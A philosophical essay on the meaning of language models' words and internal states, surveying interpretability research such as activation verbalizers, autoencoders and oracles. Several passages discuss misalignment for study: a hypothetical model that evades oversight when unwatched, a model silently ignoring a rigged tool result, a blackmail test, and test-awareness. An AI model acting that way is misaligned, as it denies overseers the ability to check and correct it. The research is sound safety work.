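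An alternative proposal is that truth for language models is a matter of consensus, supported by the human ratings used in training. This would blur the distinction between a signal for "true" and a signal for "commonly asserted", which matters a great deal when everyone believes a myth.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that patterns of inference can't give words a meaning on their own, even in the case of "and", which seems the easiest. Anyone who accepts two sentences can join them with "and", and anyone who accepts the joined sentence can infer each part. An electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages, but nothing in the circuit means "and". A follower of Brandom could reply that meaning also depends on what a community treats as correct. People treat a chatbot's sentences as claims, draw conclusions from them and complain when they are wrong, but nobody does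 this with the voltages in a circuit.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that language models have both inference and reference. As evidence that they learn more than relations among words, he points out that researchers can build bilingual dictionaries by matching the overall arrangement of word representations in two languages, without example translations. He calls this only *weak* reference, because it connects a model's representations to other representations and not directly to the world. For proper names, he thinks chains of communication are a more natural explanation of how they refer.

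### What shared English leaves open about internal states

For ordinary words and names, there is a fairly good case that models write the same English as their developers, whether a word's meaning depends on what it refers to or on its role in inference. It doesn't follow that a model's internal states have the same truth conditions as the sentences it writes.

Suppose a roadside sign displays the English sentence "The bridge is open" whenever a sensor detects that the barrier is up. The sentence is true if and only if cars can get across, while the sensor's state is accurate if and only if the barrier is up. When the deck falls into the river and nobody lowers the barrier, the sentence is false even though the sensor is working perfectly. If we assumed that the sensor's state meant the same thing as the sentence, we would look for a fault in the sensor, which has none.

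Søgaard notes that when people say a system "has semantics", they may mean that its words have content, that its internal states have content, or that it understands words. As with the roadside sign, a system's words can have content even if none of its internal states has the same content.

Burge's example assumes that the patient has a belief he expresses with the word "arthritis", and the community determines what he believes as well as what his words mean. The example doesn't close this gap for a model, because researchers still have to find out whether any internal state is related to the model's sentence in that way. A state could lead a model to write "the bridge is open" because people often say so, because a character would say so or because the user would like to hear it. Even if public language comes before thought, as Speaks holds for people, the model would have to accept the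 sentence and not merely produce it.

The gap matters most when developers use English to describe the values they want a model to have. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training and which explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic wants Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

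Suppose that after this training Claude says, whenever it is asked, that it wants people to keep appropriate oversight of AI. If externalists are right, Claude's word "oversight" refers to oversight even if Claude has some odd ideas about what that involves, just as Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano. The desire Claude describes is fulfilled only if people can check and correct what AI systems do. But the internal state that guides Claude's behaviour might be a goal that is fulfilled whenever no reviewer objects. In training, this goal could be fulfilled in almost all the same cases as the desire, because reviewers saw the work and objected if they couldn't check it. If Claude could act where no reviewer was looking, people would lose oversight, but the internal goal would still be fulfilled.

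Explaining the reasons for a value may help a model mean what its developers mean, though how much depends on the theory of meaning. For an inferentialist, the explanations connect "oversight" to many other claims, and a model that draws the right conclusions from them shares more of the word's meaning than one that can only repeat a rule. But if an internal state's content depends on what it tracks and does, good conclusions about oversight are strong evidence of shared meaning only if the state behind them also guides the model's actions. To test this, a researcher could put a model in situations where nobody objects but people can't check its work, and in others where people can check it and still object. The researcher would then compare what the model says about oversight in each situation with what it does.

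## Translating internal states into English

If Claude's word "oversight" can differ in content from the state that guides its behaviour, it would help to translate that state into English. A truth probe can't do this, because it only scores sentences that a researcher has already chosen. An *activation verbalizer* is a language model that describes another model's activations in ordinary words. A good one could add entries to Chalmers's thought log that nobody had guessed in advance.

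Training a verbalizer is difficult because nobody has a collection of activations with their correct English translations. Someone who can't read Korean has a similar problem when checking a translation from it. One solution is to ask a second translator to put the English back into Korean, then compare the result with the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to Anthropic's Claude models.

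### From an activation to a description and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor receives only this description and produces an estimate of the original activation.

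Let **h** be the original activation, scaled to a length of 1. Let *z* be the description and AR(*z*) the reconstructor's output. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

*L* = average of ‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring its output closer to **h**. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of description that lead to small errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

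FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖**h** − **m**‖²)

Here **m** is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced **m** would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from **m** and the reconstructions have an average error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The autoencoders typically reached an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after an initial round of fine-tuning, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. So even the finished descriptions lose 20 to 40% of the variance among activations. The FVE doesn't show whether the lost part affects what the model does next.

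### Why the descriptions are in English

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. Suppose a programmer made the verbalizer swap "open" and "shut" throughout its output, and made the reconstructor swap them back. The loss would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would think an open bridge was shut.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this for every such change. Let σ be any rule that exchanges texts for other texts and that a second rule, σ⁻¹, can undo. If the verbalizer applies σ and the reconstructor applies σ⁻¹, then

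AR(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = AR(*z*)

and every score based on reconstruction stays the same. This resembles Putnam's permutation argument, but the consequence is worse. Swapping the two bridges in Karl's language left the truth conditions of his sentences alone, whereas swapping "open" and "shut" gives the reader a sentence that is true exactly when the right one is false.

The verbalizer's descriptions are in English because it is first trained on English summaries. An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read many texts and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one stopped. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Later training penalized the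 verbalizer for departing from the way it wrote at this stage. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as the FVE rose.

The finished pairs don't seem to rely much on a secret code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly. But a description can be in good English and still be false. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner trained one autoencoder from ordinary summaries and another from implausible ones. Their FVEs were nearly the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's.

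### Accurate themes and invented details

Anthropic's public announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, but warns that the descriptions can be wrong. In one case, the model was processing the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the verbalizer incorrectly wrote that the text included the words "Wearing my white jacket". In another, the text was about Korean historical records, and the verbalizer named a Korean royal chronicle that the text never mentioned.

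Both mistakes are typical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model was reading and found that those about its general theme were right more often than those about details. Claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and test what they find by other methods.

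An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In five such conversations, the English descriptions of the model's internal states repeatedly mentioned the language it would switch to, well before it switched, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

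In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this. "The answer is 491" has a truth condition once we know which calculation it refers to, so this description comes close to a proper entry in a thought log.

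*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) tests whether descriptions change systematically when the activations do. For example, it subtracts the activation for "man" from the one for "king", adds the one for "woman", and checks whether the verbalizer mentions "queen". Across four open models, the expected word appeared in 80% to 87% of descriptions when the activations were taken at the words themselves, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. A verbalizer that had swapped "king" and "queen" would have failed, so this test checks meaning in a way that the FVE does not. But the test doesn't cover whole claims, and "queen" on its own has no truth condition.

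### Editing a description to change what the model does

When Claude Opus 4.6 continued the line about the carrot, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. To see whether the model was using this plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

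**d** = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then steered the model by adding a multiple of **d** to its activation at the line break. With enough steering, it stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. About half the attempts succeeded, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the description can be used to control the rhyme, but adding anything related to mice might make "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave the model a system prompt with a line of code rewarding even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, such as 42. The reward appeared in the descriptions but never in the model's answers. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions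 and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. Steering with a random direction had less effect.

The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making the word for an odd number more likely. But the result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt affect how often the model chooses an even number in the first place, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour on the public version of the model.

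### Identifying a state without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction checks only whether a description picks out the right activation. At a party, Anna might point Ben out as "the man by the window who drives the ferry". Ben actually runs a café, but if he is the only man by the window, her listener will still find him.

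Their own example describes a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that "is the model deciding to soften bad news". The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, the score stays the same when the part about bad news is deleted or replaced with something false, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

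Šekrst and Geld accept that the false description can score worse, because words about social class may lead the reconstructor to a different activation. But the score then depends on how far the words move the reconstruction, so a false claim lowers it very little if the reconstruction stays close to the right activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a link between the score and truth by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers concluded that the reconstructor provides only a weak check on individual claims.

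Šekrst and Geld think the test shows that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text, not to whether it is true. If it responded to truth, they argue, it would treat false claims related to the text the same as unrelated ones. True claims matter most because they are usually the closest. They add that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although it should have fallen if the loss penalized falsehood. The test deleted only claims about the text, so it shows nothing about claims that describe what the model was doing with the text.

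This is the better reading of the removal test. But Šekrst and Geld also conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to what a description says about a state's role, which goes further than their argument. The edits show that such words can matter. "Even numbers are rewarded" and "even numbers are penalized" are about the same subject, yet the reconstructor turned them into activations different enough to change the model's choice.

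Their answer is that the word "penalized" simply picks out a different region of activation space. The evidence for that region's role came from steering the model and watching what it did, not from the reconstruction score. This is correct, and it leads them to a useful proposal. A researcher can edit the part of a description that concerns a state's role and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part. If it does change, the researcher can steer with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts.

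### Whether the reward edit reveals a belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, that steering acts like a line in the prompt stating that even numbers carry a penalty. On this reading, steering would affect the choice in the same way whether the state was a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

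To help separate these possibilities, a researcher could steer the model as before and ask it for a number that would earn the *lowest* score. If the model now believed that the code penalized even numbers, it should choose an even one. If it had only a tendency to write odd numbers, or something like an instruction to avoid even ones, it should still choose an odd one. If the model chose an even number and also answered that the code penalized even numbers, it would have a state with the truth condition that the edited description gives it. That state would be false, since the code in the prompt still rewards even numbers. It would remain unclear whether the model believed the claim or only accepted it for the task, as with other claims supplied in a prompt.

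The same doubt applies when a description says that a model suspects it is being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that it could blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 declined and expressed no suspicion, but the verbalizer produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic found signs of such suspicion on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1% of the real conversations it checked. Making tests more realistic tended to reduce these signs.

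Šekrst and Geld accept that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but point out that it might represent only how artificial the prompt looks, which would give it a different truth condition. When the state is absent during a realistic test, the model has missed something true if the state means "this is a test", but has made no mistake if it means "this looks artificial". The effect of making tests more realistic is consistent with both readings.

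Another result slightly favours the translation "this is a test". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a direction by comparing the activations for a prompt saying that the model was being tested with those for a similar prompt that did not. Steering along this direction increased signs of suspicion even on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which looked the same as before. But steering may only have added the idea of testing to the activations. A stronger experiment would keep the conversation the same and vary the credibility of a note saying that it was a test.

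### Activation oracles

Researchers can also train a verbalizer to answer questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give a language model activations from another model and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The questions covered instructions in a system prompt, whether a text had some property, and which words came just before or after the activations.

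Researchers can ask an oracle directly about what interests them, and its training penalizes wrong answers, unlike an autoencoder's. But they can train it only on questions whose answers they can find out, and must hope it does equally well on the rest. A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that simple rewordings of the questions changed the oracles' scores by about 10%. They prefer unprompted descriptions because, when a verbalizer mentions Russian without being asked, no question has suggested it.

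A common test for oracles uses models that have learned a secret word, such as "moon", and give hints about it without ever saying it. The word isn't in the text, so an oracle can't find it by summarising the text. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used this test to check whether four oracles' confidence matched their accuracy. The oracles' stated confidence was no guide to whether their answers were correct. One wrote "100" almost every time, although only 22% of its answers were correct, and another reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong.

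Asking the same question twenty times worked better. In one example, an oracle gave 100% confidence to both a correct answer and an incorrect one, but 75% of its repeated answers matched the correct one and only 10% matched the incorrect one. If the researchers already had a list of possible words, they could compare the probabilities the oracle gave each. This raised the accuracy of the oracle that always wrote "100" from 22% to 59%, so it had information that its free answers often did not express. These figures measure confidence in the translation. A thought log would also have to record the confidence of the model whose states are being translated, which could be quite different.

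Training an oracle on a model that hides a word can also make the oracle worse at finding that word. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding one of five words, such as "leaf". In the clearest comparison, an oracle trained on an ordinary model named the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret, and to 35% for those trained on models with the same secret. The difference was much smaller for models that refused to give hints.

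A probe could still find the hidden word in the oracles' own activations, so they had kept the information. They may have failed to mention the word because it was present throughout training, so mentioning it never helped them tell one example from another. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing it, especially if the concept was always present during the oracle's training.

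### What makes a translation correct

In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein tried to translate into English the lists of numbers that programs had learned to send each other in order to cooperate. They had no example translations to learn from. They proposed that a message and an English sentence mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world. For example, if a message leaves the listener 90% sure that the bridge is open, a good translation should do the same. "There is a bridge" would be a bad translation because it would leave the listener as unsure as before about whether the bridge is open.

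This standard rules out some translations that reconstruction allows, but it is still not the same as matching truth conditions. Suppose that, in every situation the programs have met, a light on the bridge has been green exactly when the bridge was open. A listener who knew this would form the same beliefs on hearing "the light is green" as on hearing "the bridge is open". The two sentences come apart only when the light fails. For a state that means "the bridge is open", the standards give these results:

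| Description | Allows reconstruction | Same effect on a listener | Same truth condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is open" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The bridge is shut", from a pair that swaps the two words | Yes | No | No |
| "The light is green", where the light has always matched the bridge | Yes | Yes | No |

The model's later layers use the activation, so a researcher could put the reconstruction back in and check whether the model behaves as before. This would be better than measuring how far the reconstruction is from the original, because a small error might affect something important. But a pair that swapped "open" and "shut" in its descriptions would also pass, because its reconstructions would be the same. Testing the description itself requires a listener who reads it as ordinary English.

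Denamganaï ran a test of this kind on autoencoders for two fairly small open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short, true accounts of it, along with false versions that changed one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model read the verbalizer's description of one activation and tried to pick out the true account. Because the wording alone might give the answer away, Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from other conversations. If *s* is the score with the right description and *f* the score with a wrong one, the benefit of the description is

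gain = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

For Qwen, *s* was 0.615 and *f* was 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 26%. When the judge read the conversation instead of the description, the gain was almost 100%. But when the false accounts came from other conversations, most methods that used Qwen's descriptions or activations had gains of 58% to 74%. So the descriptions helped the judge identify which conversation the model was reading, but were little help in distinguishing a true claim about it from a similar false one.

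This supports Šekrst and Geld, though the verbalizer may not be the only problem. A probe on the activations gained only 17%, so a single activation may not contain many of the details that separate "trademark" from "copyright", at least in a form a simple probe can detect.

### Reporting the model's view or a person's

A description of a model's internal state can have a clear truth condition and still give someone else's view instead of the model's. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, distinguishes a *direct translator*, which reports what a model represents, from a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence.

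Suppose an AI system monitors a bridge through a camera and sensors. The sensor readings, which no person could interpret, lead it to represent that the deck is about to collapse, but the bridge looks fine on camera. If someone asks whether the bridge is safe, a direct translator answers no and a human simulator answers yes. The two give the same answer in every case where people can tell whether the bridge is safe and the system represents this correctly. Training on such cases therefore can't guarantee a direct translator.

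Activation oracles are vulnerable to this problem because people choose the answers used to train them. Karvonen and colleagues include training questions about whether a statement is true. An oracle could answer these by recovering the statement from the activations and judging its truth itself. Such an oracle would report that the statement "people use only a tenth of their brains" is false, even if the model under study treated it as true. Denamganaï cites work by Li and colleagues showing that verbalizers often report their own knowledge instead of the other model's.

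Autoencoders start with the same weakness, since Claude's summaries are guesses, based only on the text, about what a model would be thinking. Later training compares activations reconstructed from the descriptions with the actual activations, which should favour descriptions that improve on the guesses. The rabbit example is weak evidence that this happens, because anyone who had read about a carrot and needed a rhyme for "grab it" might think of "rabbit". The foreign-language examples are better evidence, because the verbalizer kept mentioning Russian before the model used it, and few people reading an English message would expect a reply in Russian.

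An experiment by Denamganaï suggests the opposite. The Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it matched the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of conversation look the same to a reader, but a probe could partly tell them apart from the activation just before the answer, with an AUROC of about 0.73. A good direct translator could have revealed this difference, but none of the verbalizer's 465 descriptions mentioned a hint. The 630 descriptions for Gemma didn't mention one either, even though the probe did better on that model.

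The verbalizer may have left out something the model represented, such as "the hint changed my answer", or the model may not have represented anything like that. The probe shows only that the activations differ when a hint has changed the answer. To find out, a researcher could steer along the probe's direction and then ask the model why it chose its answer. If steering changed the stated reason but not the answer, that would be some evidence of a state about the hint's influence, which a good translation should include.

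## Concepts for which developers have no word

A verbalizer can translate an internal state correctly only if English has a sentence with the same truth condition. But training might lead a model to sort things in ways that people have never needed to talk about. Its states could then be accurate or inaccurate even though nobody could write a sentence that expresses them.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

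Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves, is a mild case. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, tested whether probes could read the colour of the piece on each square from its activations. Linear probes did badly and small neural networks did well, which suggested that the model stored the board in some complicated way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) returned to linear probes but, instead of labelling pieces by colour, labelled a piece "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" otherwise.

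| Type of probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Linear probes on an untrained copy of the network never exceeded 37% accuracy, so the model had learned to represent the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) suggests why it represents the board this way. The model predicts moves for Black and White in turn, and a move by either player must trap a line of the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own. To apply this rule, the model must distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, but it doesn't need their colour.

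The first two moves of a game show how the vocabularies differ. White starts with pieces on D4 and E5, and Black with pieces on D5 and E4. Black plays F5, which traps the piece on E5 and turns it black. White replies at D6, which traps the piece on D5 and turns it white.

| Square | After F5, with White to move | After D6, with Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | White, mine | White, yours |
| D5 | Black, yours | White, yours |
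| E4 | Black, yours | Black, mine |

The piece on D4 stays white but goes from "mine" to "yours" because it is now Black's turn. The piece on D5 changes colour but is "yours" both times.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two vocabularies. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

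*c* = *m* × *t*

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives the right colour in all four cases. A neural network can compute their product, so the successful probes for black and white were probably doing the translation themselves.

Nanda and colleagues also steered the model along the new directions to change who owned a piece. Its predicted moves then differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.10 moves, compared with 2.72 without steering. So "the piece on D4 belongs to the player to move" is much more likely to be the right translation than "the piece on D4 is white". English could already express the right truth condition, but the first researchers hadn't thought to look for it.

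### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so that each has concepts the other lacks, and even concepts that seem shared differ on close inspection. They propose *neologisms*, new words that would let people and machines refer to each other's concepts. People already borrow or invent words when existing ones don't fit a concept. The Korean word "jeong", for example, stands for an affection that develops only over time and can include hate as well as love, so "affection" is a poor translation.

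A new word could also discourage people from seeing their own concepts in a machine. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name suggests the unit tracks what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out.

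Their best evidence that machines have concepts people lack comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world title. The grandmasters didn't already know the concepts but could learn them.

One objection to inventing words is that a long description in existing English can express the same concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine, and that without the word "house" nobody could coin "houseboat". This is a good reason to invent words, but if such a description exists and is accurate, it has the same truth condition as the word that would replace it.

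### Training a word into a frozen model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. For each word, they added a token and initially gave it the same list of numbers as an ordinary word, such as "single". They then wrote requests containing the new token, like "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer", and paired each request with one answer that illustrated the concept and one that didn't. Training changed only the new token's list of numbers, to make the answers that illustrated the concept more likely.

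For each of seven simple concepts, they used 2,100 training examples and tested the word on 100 new questions. Let *b* be the model's usual score on some measure, *d* the score of the training answers, and *x* the model's score when the request includes the new word. The result is the share of the gap that the word closes:

(*x* − *b*) / (*d* − *b*)

For example, the model's answers were usually 42.9 sentences long, while the training answers for one word averaged 1.2. Using that word shortened the model's answers to about two sentences, which closed 98% of the gap.

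The researchers also asked the model what its new words meant. It had never seen their definitions, but it could often say something relevant. To check these explanations, the researchers replaced the new word in a request with the model's explanation and measured the effect. They tested single-word synonyms and longer descriptions, which a Gemini model compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions.

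| What the word was trained to produce | New word | Longer description | Best of the main synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average for all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

In an earlier, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, and one of them was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training answers. The same instruction reduced the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*,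 a word that works like another for machines, though to people the two seem unrelated.

### Whether a word that works has a shared meaning

Shouting "Boo!" reliably makes people jump, but nobody can use "Boo!" to say something true or false. A word's effect on a model therefore doesn't show that the word has a truth condition, let alone one that people and the model share.

Unlike "Boo!", the new words work as parts of requests, and the researchers could combine two of them or negate one with fairly good results. A request also has something close to a truth condition, since "Give me a short answer" is fulfilled exactly when "the answer is short" is true. But it is hard to tell which fulfilment condition the model has learned.

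The word for wrong answers is an example. Gemma described such answers as lacking "complete, coherent, or meaningful" content, and the longer description called for replies such as a random word or a string of characters. That description closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself did. But "Rome is the capital of France" is complete, coherent and wrong, so the description and the word "wrong" have different truth conditions. The test could not show this difference because a string of random characters is also a bad answer.

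"Lack" may also be less strange than it looks, since a short answer leaves a lot out and the models might have taken a "lack answer" to be one with something missing. To test this, a researcher could show a model two recipes for tiramisu, a long one that omits the coffee and a short one that includes everything, and ask which is the "lack" recipe. If the model chose the short one, and also concluded from "Ben's reply was lack" that Ben had been brief, it would be using "lack" to mean "short". People could then adopt that meaning, and the word would have a shared truth condition. If the model could only give short answers when asked for "lack" ones, it would have learned something more like a signal.

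A full test would also require the model to use the new word itself. Hewitt and colleagues added the new words only to Gemma's input vocabulary, so the model could read them in prompts but couldn't write them in its replies.

### Alien contents and alien ways of fixing them

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that an AI system's outputs have *alien content*, which no person can currently express. They imagine a program that searches medical records, weather reports and traffic data to find out why people in some community are dying younger. The cause it identifies shows up in some hospital patients, a flock of birds and a recent spell of high air pressure. It might be a disease without a name, or something that doesn't fit categories like "disease".

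Alien content is different from an alien *metasemantics*, an unfamiliar way for words to get their content. People's words might get their content from intentions, conventions or chains of earlier use. The meaning of GPT-3's sentence "snow is white" may instead have depended on how the Common Crawl archive collected and stored the web pages used to train the model. Cappelen and Dever point out that alien content and an alien metasemantics can each occur without the other. Even if the sentence's meaning did depend on the archive, it could still mean that snow is white.

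They don't think that just anything can fix content. For example, the positions of a pet rock's quartz crystals can't give the rock the message that it's snowing. The crystals stay where they are whatever the weather, so they can't explain why the message would be true in some situations and false in others. An alien way of fixing truth conditions must at least explain such differences. If it can, the common view about belief is unaffected, because that view is about what a belief's truth condition is, not how the belief came to have it.

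Alien content could be more of a threat, depending on how alien it is. Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* sorts the examples from Cappelen and Dever into three kinds. The unnamed cause of death is like Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. A person might find such a word hard to learn, but it is an ordinary predicate, and Eklund doesn't count a language as alien just because it contains words like this.

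A stranger language might have sentences with truth conditions but no names or predicates. Eklund discusses one that Agustín Rayo devised, in which strings of symbols pick out sets of possible worlds, as coordinates pick out points on a map. It is hard to tell when such a language is really alien, because a string that looks like nonsense may mean something easy to say in English. For example, a community could use "Socrates Plato" to say that the two names belong to the same person. Eklund also doubts that matching strings with sets of worlds is enough to make the strings represent anything.

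The strangest languages would have no truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that GPT-3's outputs might express constraints on probabilities, or rules for updating some kind of score. Eklund thinks both kinds of language are possible, mostly because he has found no good argument that they aren't. He also notes that a system that learns by general methods could learn English with its usual structure. If AI systems developed their own language, we would have less reason to expect it to resemble ours.

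### Evidence that models share human concepts

Recent work on *neurons*, the units inside a layer that each produce a single number, suggests that language models' concepts are mostly familiar. Anthropic (2023) had called neurons a poor place to look for concepts because many respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

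In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting their positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. Many apparent mixtures turn out to have grown from one idea. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". No English word covers exactly these cases, but the description is easy to follow.

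*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel, and also when it is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automatic description of what activates this neuron didn't mention John. The neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts if we look only at what activates it, but its effect on the output is consistent.

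English descriptions can also be used to predict what neurons do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used descriptions written by AI agents to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. A description could get details wrong and still pass this test, because random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong outputs with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong outputs could repair.

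According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn more generally, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, that standard methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A readable label is therefore weak evidence unless the same method fails on an untrained network, as the Othello probes did.

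Even if every neuron had a good English label, the states they make up together might not have one. "Grue", for example, combines only the familiar ideas of green, blue, observation and a date. A model also uses many neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%, but the largest needed about twenty times as many in total. A description listing them all would be too long for anyone to use.

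Methods that identify concepts through words may also miss concepts that have no word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) identified internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, and found that they sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The easiest concepts to find may be the ones most similar to human concepts.

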